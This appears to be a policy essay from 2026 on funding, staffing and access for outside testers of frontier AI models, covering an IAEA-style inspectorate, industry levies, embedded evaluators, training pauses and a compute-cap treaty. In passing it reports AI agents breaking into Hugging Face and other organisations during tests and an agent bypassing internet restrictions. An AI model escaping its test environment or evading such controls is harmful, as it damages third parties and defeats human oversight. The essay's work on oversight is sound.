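An AI inspectorate would also be tempted to borrow, taking testers from national institutes and evaluator models from the companies. It would find it harder than the agency does to protect itself from charges of bias. A laboratory can measure a coded dust sample without knowing its origin, but a tester usually knows whose model is being tested, or may be able to find out by asking it. A state that faced a bad result could point to the British or American testers on loan and call the result political.

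### Pay and length of service

The agency pays its staff on the UN scale. A senior technical post, grade P-5, has a net base salary of roughly $100,000 a year, and a cost-of-living allowance for Vienna brings it to about $150,000. Most staff pay no income tax on it. The British institute's top salary of £145,000 leaves about £89,000 ($118,000) after income tax and National Insurance. An international inspectorate could therefore pay a senior tester more after tax than the best-funded national institute does, though still far less than an AI company.

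Professional staff normally start on a three-year contract, and the agency rarely keeps them beyond seven years. The limit spreads posts among member states and prevents anyone from staying for life. The agency also loses experienced inspectors this way, so it makes exceptions. An AI inspectorate would lose less from such a limit, because seven years is more than twice as long as the British institute has existed, and a tester's inside knowledge of a laboratory goes out of date much sooner than knowledge of a reactor. Slow hiring would be a bigger problem. International organisations often take half a year or longer to fill a post, and by then a specialist who knows current models will probably have had other offers.

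### What the same money would buy

Suppose states gave an AI inspectorate the $186 million that they owe for safeguards, and it hired 200 technical staff, about twice as many as the British institute. I assume that each P-5 employee costs $250,000 a year, including salary, pension, health insurance, school fees and moves. That is plausible for a senior specialist, because the agency's 2024 staff bill of €397.0 million for roughly 2,500 people of all grades averages about €160,000 each. Administration takes 22%, the same share as at the agency.

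The rest could pay for test campaigns. A campaign of fifty rounds at 50 million tokens per attempt costs up to $2.2 million at GPT-6 Astra's list prices, about as much as 35 of the agency's checks in the field. The table shows how many campaigns the remaining money would fund each year at three levels of pay. The middle level is a $2 million company package spread over four years. The second-to-last column assumes that 28% of dues are late, as they were for 2025. The last column assumes that the United States and China don't take part, which would cut the inspectorate's income by 45%.

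| Cost per technical employee | Staff bill | Campaigns if all members pay | Campaigns if 28% of dues are late | Campaigns without the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 (civil service) | $50 million | 43 | 19 | 13 |
| $500,000 (laboratory, low) | $100 million | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 million (laboratory) | $200 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At civil-service pay, a fully funded inspectorate could do its job for a year. Running one test campaign on each of 16 models, as many as the British institute tested in its first year, costs $35 million in total. That leaves about $60 million for building new test suites, buying software flaws and running its own computers. At $1 million per person, salaries alone would exceed the budget, so an inspectorate would have to attract most of its staff with something other than pay, as the British institute does.

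Staff and offices are fixed costs, so a 28% shortfall in income from late dues cuts the inspectorate's money for testing by more than half. It could still pay for 19 campaigns for its 16 models, but would have almost nothing left for new test suites.

The freeze would hurt even an inspectorate whose members all paid their dues. If longer tasks raise the cost of an attempt three- to sixfold a year, the bill for testing 16 models would grow in 7 to 11 months from $35 million to $95 million, which is all the money left after salaries and administration. Better models that need fewer tokens would slow this growth. But the IAEA plans its budget two years ahead, and its members have let it grow 4% in four years. An AI inspectorate funded on those terms would have to shrink its token budgets just as newer models gain most from large ones. Its founders could avoid this by tying dues to the cost of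 testing or by requiring developers to supply their models for free.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Supporters of an AI inspectorate cite the agency as proof that rival powers will fund a shared body of inspectors for decades, as they have since 1957. Its findings also carry more weight than an American or Chinese report would, because its staff come from many countries and both the United States and China sit on its board. Belfield's point that AI inspectors would have few companies to visit also supports the comparison. The agency is about as good a model as any for money and staff, since an AI inspectorate would collect dues from the same finance ministries and hire under similar rules.

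The comparison is much weaker on time. The agency sets its detection goals by how long a state would need to turn material into a weapon. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that inspectors can handle directly, it aims to detect the loss of about a bomb's worth within a month, and for low-enriched uranium within a year. Those goals have hardly changed in decades, because uranium's properties don't change and inspectors can keep using the same instruments. An AI inspectorate would have no such fixed period. If it promised to test each model within four months, the time horizon of frontier models would double in that time, and on cyber tasks it might double twice or more.

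Iran shows how badly access can fail and why nuclear inspectors can still recover. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its board that for almost a year it had been unable to see any of the declared sites hit by military attacks in June 2025, so it could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. It had missed its one-month goal by nearly eleven months, and a larger budget would not have restored access. Inspectors who return can still weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the last figure, although some of it may have moved. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, a tester who returned to an AI laboratory after a year would find models with about eight times the time horizon and would have to write new tests before starting.

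The measurements also differ, because a scale gives the mass of a piece of metal within a known error, whereas a test score shows only the least a model can do. Inspectors can seal a drum of uranium and see later whether anyone has opened it, but anyone with access to the file containing a model's parameters can copy it without altering the original.

An AI inspectorate would differ from the agency in whom it inspects. The agency's full safeguards apply to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The United States and China, the two largest payers, are therefore mostly paying for inspections of other countries, which is a good deal for them. An AI inspectorate would spend most of its time on American and Chinese companies. The agency's history shows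 that the two countries will help pay for inspecting others, though often late, but gives little evidence that they would pay for inspections of their own leading companies.

The agency didn't begin with strong powers either. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 war, and in 1997 the board approved an additional agreement that lets them look for undeclared activity in states that sign it. Supporters can argue that an AI inspectorate could likewise start small and gain access after a scandal. That is politically plausible, but the agency's change took six years. At a doubling time of four months, six years is 18 doublings, and states would be writing the new rules for models nobody had in mind when the scandal broke.

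Some of these objections are weaker if the inspectorate counts computer chips instead of testing models. A data centre stays where it is for years, so inspectors could visit it, count the machines and seal some of them, much as they do at an enrichment plant. Member states would learn from the count how large a model someone could train there, but not what the model could do.

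## Testers paid by industry or placed inside laboratories

Developers have the money, computers and newest models that an inspectorate would struggle to get from finance ministries. Two plans from 2026 would let outsiders use these resources. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body that the laboratories would pay for. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent testers work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.

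### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks the United States to set up a standards body for frontier models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The laboratories would pay most of the cost, because the body would have to hire first-rate specialists and test on a large scale. TechCentral, a South African news site, describes a board with a majority of independent members, but Hassabis writes only that the board "includes" independent experts, which would leave room for company representatives to outvote them.

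Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. Thirty days is long by current standards. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, a tester could make 16 attempts in a row at Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest network, compared with two in five days. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model three days before release would still comply. The window also excludes the months in which companies use a model internally before release.

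Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every three months and dropping any that models have saturated. If a suite takes six months to build and must last three, and the frontier's horizon doubles every four months, the suite's longest task must be nearly five times the frontier's horizon when work starts, by the formula for a suite's useful life. The body must also always have two suites under construction. An organisation with the industry's money could manage that. Developers would help write the first tests, and the body would later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model on them.

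Rival executives praised the plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, though another AI leader warned that industry agreement would not be enough to win over the government. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Hassabis had hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, but the plan does not appear to have got beyond that review. The companies have instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according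 to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### What a levy would raise

Hassabis gives no budget, but a small levy on revenue shows what the industry could afford. In September Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion, slightly above the $65 billion reported for Anthropic. Neither company has confirmed its figure. A levy of 0.1% on both would raise

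0.001 × ($70 billion + $65 billion) = $135 million a year.

The two companies earn that in just under nine hours. The sum is about one and a half times the British institute's annual budget and nearly three-quarters of what states owe the IAEA for safeguards. Employing 200 technical staff at $250,000 each and spending 22% on administration, as in the budget for a state-funded inspectorate, would leave about $55 million. That would pay for one test campaign on each of 16 models ($35 million), with $20 million left for new test suites.

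States can freeze an agency's dues for years, whereas income from a levy grows with the companies' sales. That income might need to grow, because longer tasks could raise the cost of test attempts three- to sixfold a year. If sales stayed flat, the levy rate would have to rise to 0.15–0.23% after one year and 0.3–1% after two. Companies could easily afford the lower rates but would probably oppose the highest.

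The $135 million also depends on the tax base. A levy on the previous year's revenue would raise much less from companies growing this fast. Google sells AI inside many other products, so its share would be hard to calculate, and a developer that gives away its models may have little revenue to tax. A model that a company keeps for its own use brings in no direct revenue but still needs testing.

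In August METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments from private donors in six months, more than half of what the levy would bring in a year. Those commitments may cover several years, and donors can stop giving, but METR doesn't have to ask the companies it examines for money.

### Desks, badges and redactions

On 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". SE Gyges (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. According to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, they would get desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings without editorial control.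 Altman promised to do the same.

Such access would shorten the access delay more than any release deadline could, because testers could examine a model while the company was still training it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The promise also improved on the terms testers had accepted months before. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing.

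Anthropic announced in September that it was working on a partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. On 15 October, 33 days after the promise, it announced that METR had started work inside the company. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. OpenAI took 65 days and announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows both companies' arrangements.

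| Company | Tester | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture) | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
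| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a second study awaits agreement |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication on internal-only models |
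| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Outside assessors have far less access at OpenAI than employees do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI if they have a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four studies examines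 whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say these terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but they also worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation and know how such a study runs.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce plans to publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined, so outsiders will be able to check that claim early in 2027.

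METR's report on how fast Anthropic is improving its AI shows why inside access matters. Its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed depended partly on results for unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a jump at Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk.

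### Who pays and who chooses

Testers who depend on the companies for money may go easy on them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares an industry-funded testing body with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against industry influence by requiring more public governors than industry ones, though public governors can also develop conflicts of interest over time. The Council would therefore use only money from neutral sources to define what counts as safe, and spend the industry's money on shared testing equipment.

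A levy deals with part of the problem, because a company would pay the same percentage whatever the tests found and couldn't switch to a more lenient tester. The companies could still lobby together for a lower rate or a friendlier board.

Companies can influence embedded testers even without paying them a salary, because they choose the testers, set the scope and can decline to renew. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies supply access and tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce also works unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the company controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely agrees to one.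 *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between a laboratory and an auditor.

### Chinese developers

Hassabis wants his tests to apply to frontier models from every country, but he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them. Exclusion from the American market would matter only to developers that want to sell there. According to TechCentral, the founder of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, argues that security comes from broad access to models, and the company released its latest model openly. Developers that don't sell in America would also escape the levy, and American developers could object that they were paying for tests their rivals avoided.

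Outsiders can test Chinese models after release, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, but not models the companies keep private. In September Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. This would show each side's best work to the people most able to copy it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some people consider such reviews unlikely because the competition is so fierce.

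The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting an American body, funded by American companies, as the judge of international standards. Under Hassabis's plan, the American government would still decide which models reached those allies.

### A few hundred people

More funding can't quickly increase the number of people who can do this work. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and METR has about 30 people in total, so there are probably a few hundred experienced outside testers worldwide. A levy-funded body with 200 technical staff would need a large share of them, and would have to hire many from the institutes that test models now. If ten developers each admitted a team of 20, those teams would need another 200 people.

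Teams of six are much easier to fill but may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He adds that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. AI agents could do some of the reading, though not yet reliably.

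Demand for testers is about to grow. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law requiring independent audits of large developers every year from 2028, and a federal bill that would require assessments every six months. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold between annual audits and nearly threefold between six-monthly ones, though the more frequent audits would need more people.

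The small pool also explains most of the doubts about affiliations. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for ties to the AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about dangerous AI. The spouse of one lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though METR says this happened after the investigation ended. SE Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would usually have to step aside.

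Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the laboratories are well suited to testing models. Both points are fair, and strict rules on conflicts of interest would have drawbacks. A one-year waiting period, for example, would keep out the people with the freshest knowledge of how a laboratory works. METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic and OpenAI, which is some evidence against capture, although a reader can't know what a tester with fewer ties to the companies would have added.

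### Checking the testers instead

An international body could leave the testing to these organisations and check their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a national "auditor of auditors", like the board that oversees the accountants of companies listed in the United States. It would approve auditors and could revoke their approval. In September California passed a law that lets the state recognise qualified evaluators, though no developer has to hire one. An international body could set common conditions for such recognition, read the evaluators' reports and rerun a sample of their tests.

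This would cost only about $14 million a year, or about $700,000 each if twenty member states shared it. Thirty staff at $250,000 each and a repeat of one-tenth of the campaigns on 16 models would account for about $11 million, and administration for the rest. It would also need just a small share of the scarce specialists, and the companies would have to admit fewer outsiders.

But the body could be no surer of a company's claims than the testers were. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible. The body could confirm that METR had reasoned well from what it saw at Anthropic without knowing what METR had not seen.

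Redactions would cause a similar problem. Transluce's unredacted findings, including anything about internal-only models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and not to any government. An international body would need those findings too, and companies that worry about leaks from six testers would worry more about an office with staff from 20 countries. Without them, the body could rerun tests only on released models, although the strongest reason for placing testers inside the laboratories is that much of the danger arises before release.

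Gaps between the testers' assignments would be even harder to detect. A body that read all four of OpenAI's reports might find each one sound and not notice that nobody had checked whether the company keeps its commitments. It would also have no report from a developer that admitted no testers. And because most testers come from the same small community and use many of the same tools, a checker that hired from that community might well share their blind spots.

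Periodic reviews would also lag behind changes to a company's systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they recommend continuous automated monitoring between full audits. The international body would therefore need a live feed from inside the company, which is much more intrusive than reading reports.

The host state could withhold findings as well as models. The Council on Foreign Relations expects that a body testing frontier models will inevitably produce information that matters to national security. If an American tester learned that a model could break into a weapons system, the government would probably classify the finding, and the international body would receive a report without it.

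## What the 2026 training pauses gave outside testers

Testers who can't work faster could still keep up if developers worked more slowly. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work, including training. These halts gave outside testers at most about four weeks with one model, and several of them stopped testing too.

The table lists the pauses in order. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *Pretraining* is the earlier stage, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text.

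| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | OpenAI | Use of frontier models with code or internet tools in research clusters | Other research; later, code in restricted environments |
| From 23 July | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Other training |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on GPT-6 Astra that fell short of new security rules | Astra work that met the rules |
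| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Apparently, work without tools |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |
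| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next models, until January; general release of new frontier models | Research with existing models |

### When testing stopped too

The companies stopped many of their tests in the summer halts because the halts followed accidents during testing. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Most tests of dangerous abilities need code execution, internet access or both. OpenAI later allowed code execution again with tighter restrictions and checked each job before restarting it. In mid-August, many Astra jobs were still waiting for secure environments.

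Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that a week later the company disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests, and that its staff discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 runs. Outside testers of Claude's cyber skills probably lost time during the halt, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic gave them longer with a model afterwards.

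OpenAI's September pause also covered testing. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's decision to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use". In any case, the British institute could have used the time only to catch up on models it already had, because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from it and did not reverse that request until October.

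Outside testers may also have to pay for the security that companies now expect. KTVU reports that Meta blamed a break-in by its own model, disclosed in August, on a misconfiguration during tests by the cyber-testing company Irregular. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. If an inspectorate had to monitor its runs as closely, testing 16 models at 50 million tokens per attempt would cost about $42 million a year instead of $35 million.

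### Four weeks with Astra

The best evidence that the pauses helped outside testers comes from August. On the 7th, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its safety framework, in its Astra model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that government agencies and selected safety organisations were helping to evaluate the model. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. It began releasing the model a few days later.

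That is almost four weeks from the first warning to release. In July, some testers had complained to Axios of getting only days. The British institute was among those that tested Astra before release. In four weeks it could have run Astra on its Zero Energy network 15 times in a row, at the model's median of 42.6 hours per run. But there is no public evidence of when OpenAI first planned to release Astra, so the pause may have added four weeks or none. Testers may also have received the model before 7 August.

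No outside tester is known to have finished a new test because of a pause. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the institute published its results on 1 December, so the work must have started before the July break-in. METR's new tasks appeared in November, but it had been working on longer tasks since January. A two-week pause is about a tenth of the time it took to build Zero Energy.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a model gives testers one fewer to examine before release, but it may also prevent them from seeing the behaviour that alarmed the company. There is no public evidence that any outsider tested GPT-6.1 Astra. By 1 December the British institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

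Holding back a finished model helps outside testers most when they already have access to it. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. The British institute could publish its findings on Claude Mythos Preview within six days of the announcement because it had the model in advance.

### Anthropic's next model

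Anthropic moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the models' parameters from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions and values. Some news reports in late November, such as one on the Polish-language site Polish Express, instead said the delay was for safety checks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, both report that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

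Outside testers get six more weeks to prepare for Anthropic's next model, a little over a quarter of the time that Zero Energy took, but no time with the model itself, because it doesn't exist yet. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The second group alone is about as large as the British institute's whole technical staff and more than three times the size of METR. Most of the extra effort is therefore going into the company's own checks.

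Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. Testers who normally get a model just before release could therefore wait longer after it is built to see it. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that launches inside the company were delayed too, so Anthropic is not just keeping finished models for its own use. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. This security could also be an obstacle for outside testers, who would need permission to work in the clusters or have to accept less access.

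### The case for slowing down

Supporters of a slowdown argue that safety work, including testing, can't catch up while models improve this fast. Their slogan, "pacing the frontier", is the name of an open letter that Amodei linked to in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the models of that period revealed little about the dangers of later ones, because they couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Today's models can do both, and he argues that if slowing down gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, they could use the time to make models much safer. He wants training to continue, with companies taking enough time to make models safe and outside evaluators confirming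 that they have.

Amodei is mainly concerned with alignment, but he also lists more time for testing among the benefits, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. An extra year is long enough for testers to build two networks like Zero Energy one after the other, and two years is long enough for four. Testers could also measure each model at large token budgets before the next one replaced it.

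A lasting slowdown would help more than a short halt. If the horizon doubles every four months, a suite whose longest task is four times the frontier's horizon when work on it begins will be outgrown in eight months. If the suite takes six months to build, that leaves only two months of useful life. A complete six-week halt by every developer would raise that to about three and a half months, but only once. If the doubling time rose to eight months and stayed there, every such suite would last ten months. But developers would have to work at half speed for two years to give testers one extra year.

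### Rivals keep going

The companies have paused at different times, and an inspectorate would have to keep up with all of them. Suppose every company improves at the same rate and the leader is L months ahead of the next. If the leader stops for P months, the frontier arrives later by

min(P, L) months.

If the leading company is three months ahead, a six-week halt on its part delays the frontier by six weeks, but a six-month halt delays it by only three months, because the second company has caught up by then. A halt by any other company doesn't delay the frontier. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Constantin notes that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

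The same limit applies to countries. Amodei estimates, according to Mathur's report, that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. A pause by every American company would therefore delay the frontier by at most six to 12 months, less than the year or two he hopes for. He would widen the lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and protecting models better against theft. China has little reason to help with that. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

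A pause by one company still helps testers working on that company's models. The British institute, for example, could use Anthropic's six-week pause to finish its work on Mythos, though it couldn't assume that no stronger model had appeared elsewhere.

Companies may also be reluctant to stop for long. Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly. But Nolan reports that its shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement, which is slight evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay.

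### Existing models keep improving

Users can get more out of a model after its training ends. The British institute's July estimate of the frontier's time horizon on cyber tasks was seven times as long with its large token budget as with its small one. That is 2.8 doublings, or four to 13 months of progress, depending on which of the institute's doubling times one uses. Anyone who can pay for the tokens can get that gain during a training pause, and better tools and instructions would add to it.

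This objection is weaker against testers than against people who hope a pause will keep the world safe. Testers can also raise their budgets, and they are more likely to find a model's limits if it stays the newest for longer. A pause in training would therefore help them even if the model's measured abilities kept rising.

Developers can also continue research during a pause, so a delayed model may start from better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If the estimate is right, the suite in the example above stays useful for two or three more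 days instead of six more weeks. Lifland believes a slowdown of many years is necessary, and that it requires an agreement with China. He would rather pause AI research and development now and negotiate, or limit the computing power companies devote to it.

### A waiting period

Lifland is more hopeful about another of Anthropic's measures. Whenever the company trains a model more capable than any before it, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for a law that would set such a wait at 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the coming acceleration, would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the longer wait by about two months. He stresses that the estimates are very uncertain and assume, generously, that the wait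 starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

A waiting period is also better for testers than delayed pretraining, because a finished model exists during the wait. The six METR employees at Anthropic, who have much the same access as staff, could in principle use those 14 days. Other outsiders would need a right to access the model. Amodei also wants mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a law could require these tests to take place during the wait. That would remove most of the access delay, because testers would start within days of the end of training instead of shortly before release.

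Time to test would still achieve little if nobody had to act on the results. thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major companies already test their models and that mandatory tests could prove toothless as well. Amodei's proposed law would partly address this by letting the government block releases and internal use. The length of the wait also matters. At Astra's median speed, a tester could make seven consecutive runs on Zero Energy in 14 days and about 50 in 90 days. If the next network takes five months to build, testers would need to have it ready before the wait began.

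## Compute caps in a draft treaty

Anthropic can end its training delay whenever it likes, and its competitors can ignore the delay. A treaty could instead cap compute for every developer in the member states until those states agreed to lift the cap. The fullest draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has fifteen articles with commentary. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of what states could sign. Both this draft and an older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrow from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

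Scher and colleagues propose the caps to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would keep the caps for decades if necessary, but they concede that no government is ready to agree to this. The caps would also give testers more time, as a side effect.

### The limits and the technical body

The draft counts training compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a processor performs.

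| Training run (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of models older than the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

The draft treaty deliberately sets its cap below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times as much computing as the cap allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They compare this limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped ships they already had. Under the draft treaty, people could still run existing models, because states can't recall published parameters.

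Member states would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips to declared sites. A group is large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, which means few people could break the cap with unmonitored chips. At the declared sites, inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

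A Coalition Technical Body would act as the inspectorate. Its staff would read the code and data for each training run above 10²², keep the list of approved techniques and order a pause if a model in training showed worrying abilities. They could also test any model trained within the limits, mainly to check whether the limits were still low enough. Most members might see only a summary of the results, but the United States and China would receive everything the body produced. The two countries would initially form the Executive Council, pay the whole regular budget and each hold a veto. The body's head could change a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need the council's approval. By comparison, the IAEA's board took six years to give its inspectors new powers after the Iraq scandal.

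### Limits on research

A cap on compute does not stop developers from getting more out of it. *Algorithmic efficiency*, the ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, has risen quickly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold increase per year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold per year. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

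If efficiency triples every year, states have to divide the limits by three every year to hold abilities constant. The 16-chip threshold would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, or in about a year and a half if efficiency grew sixfold a year. States would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Barnett concludes that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

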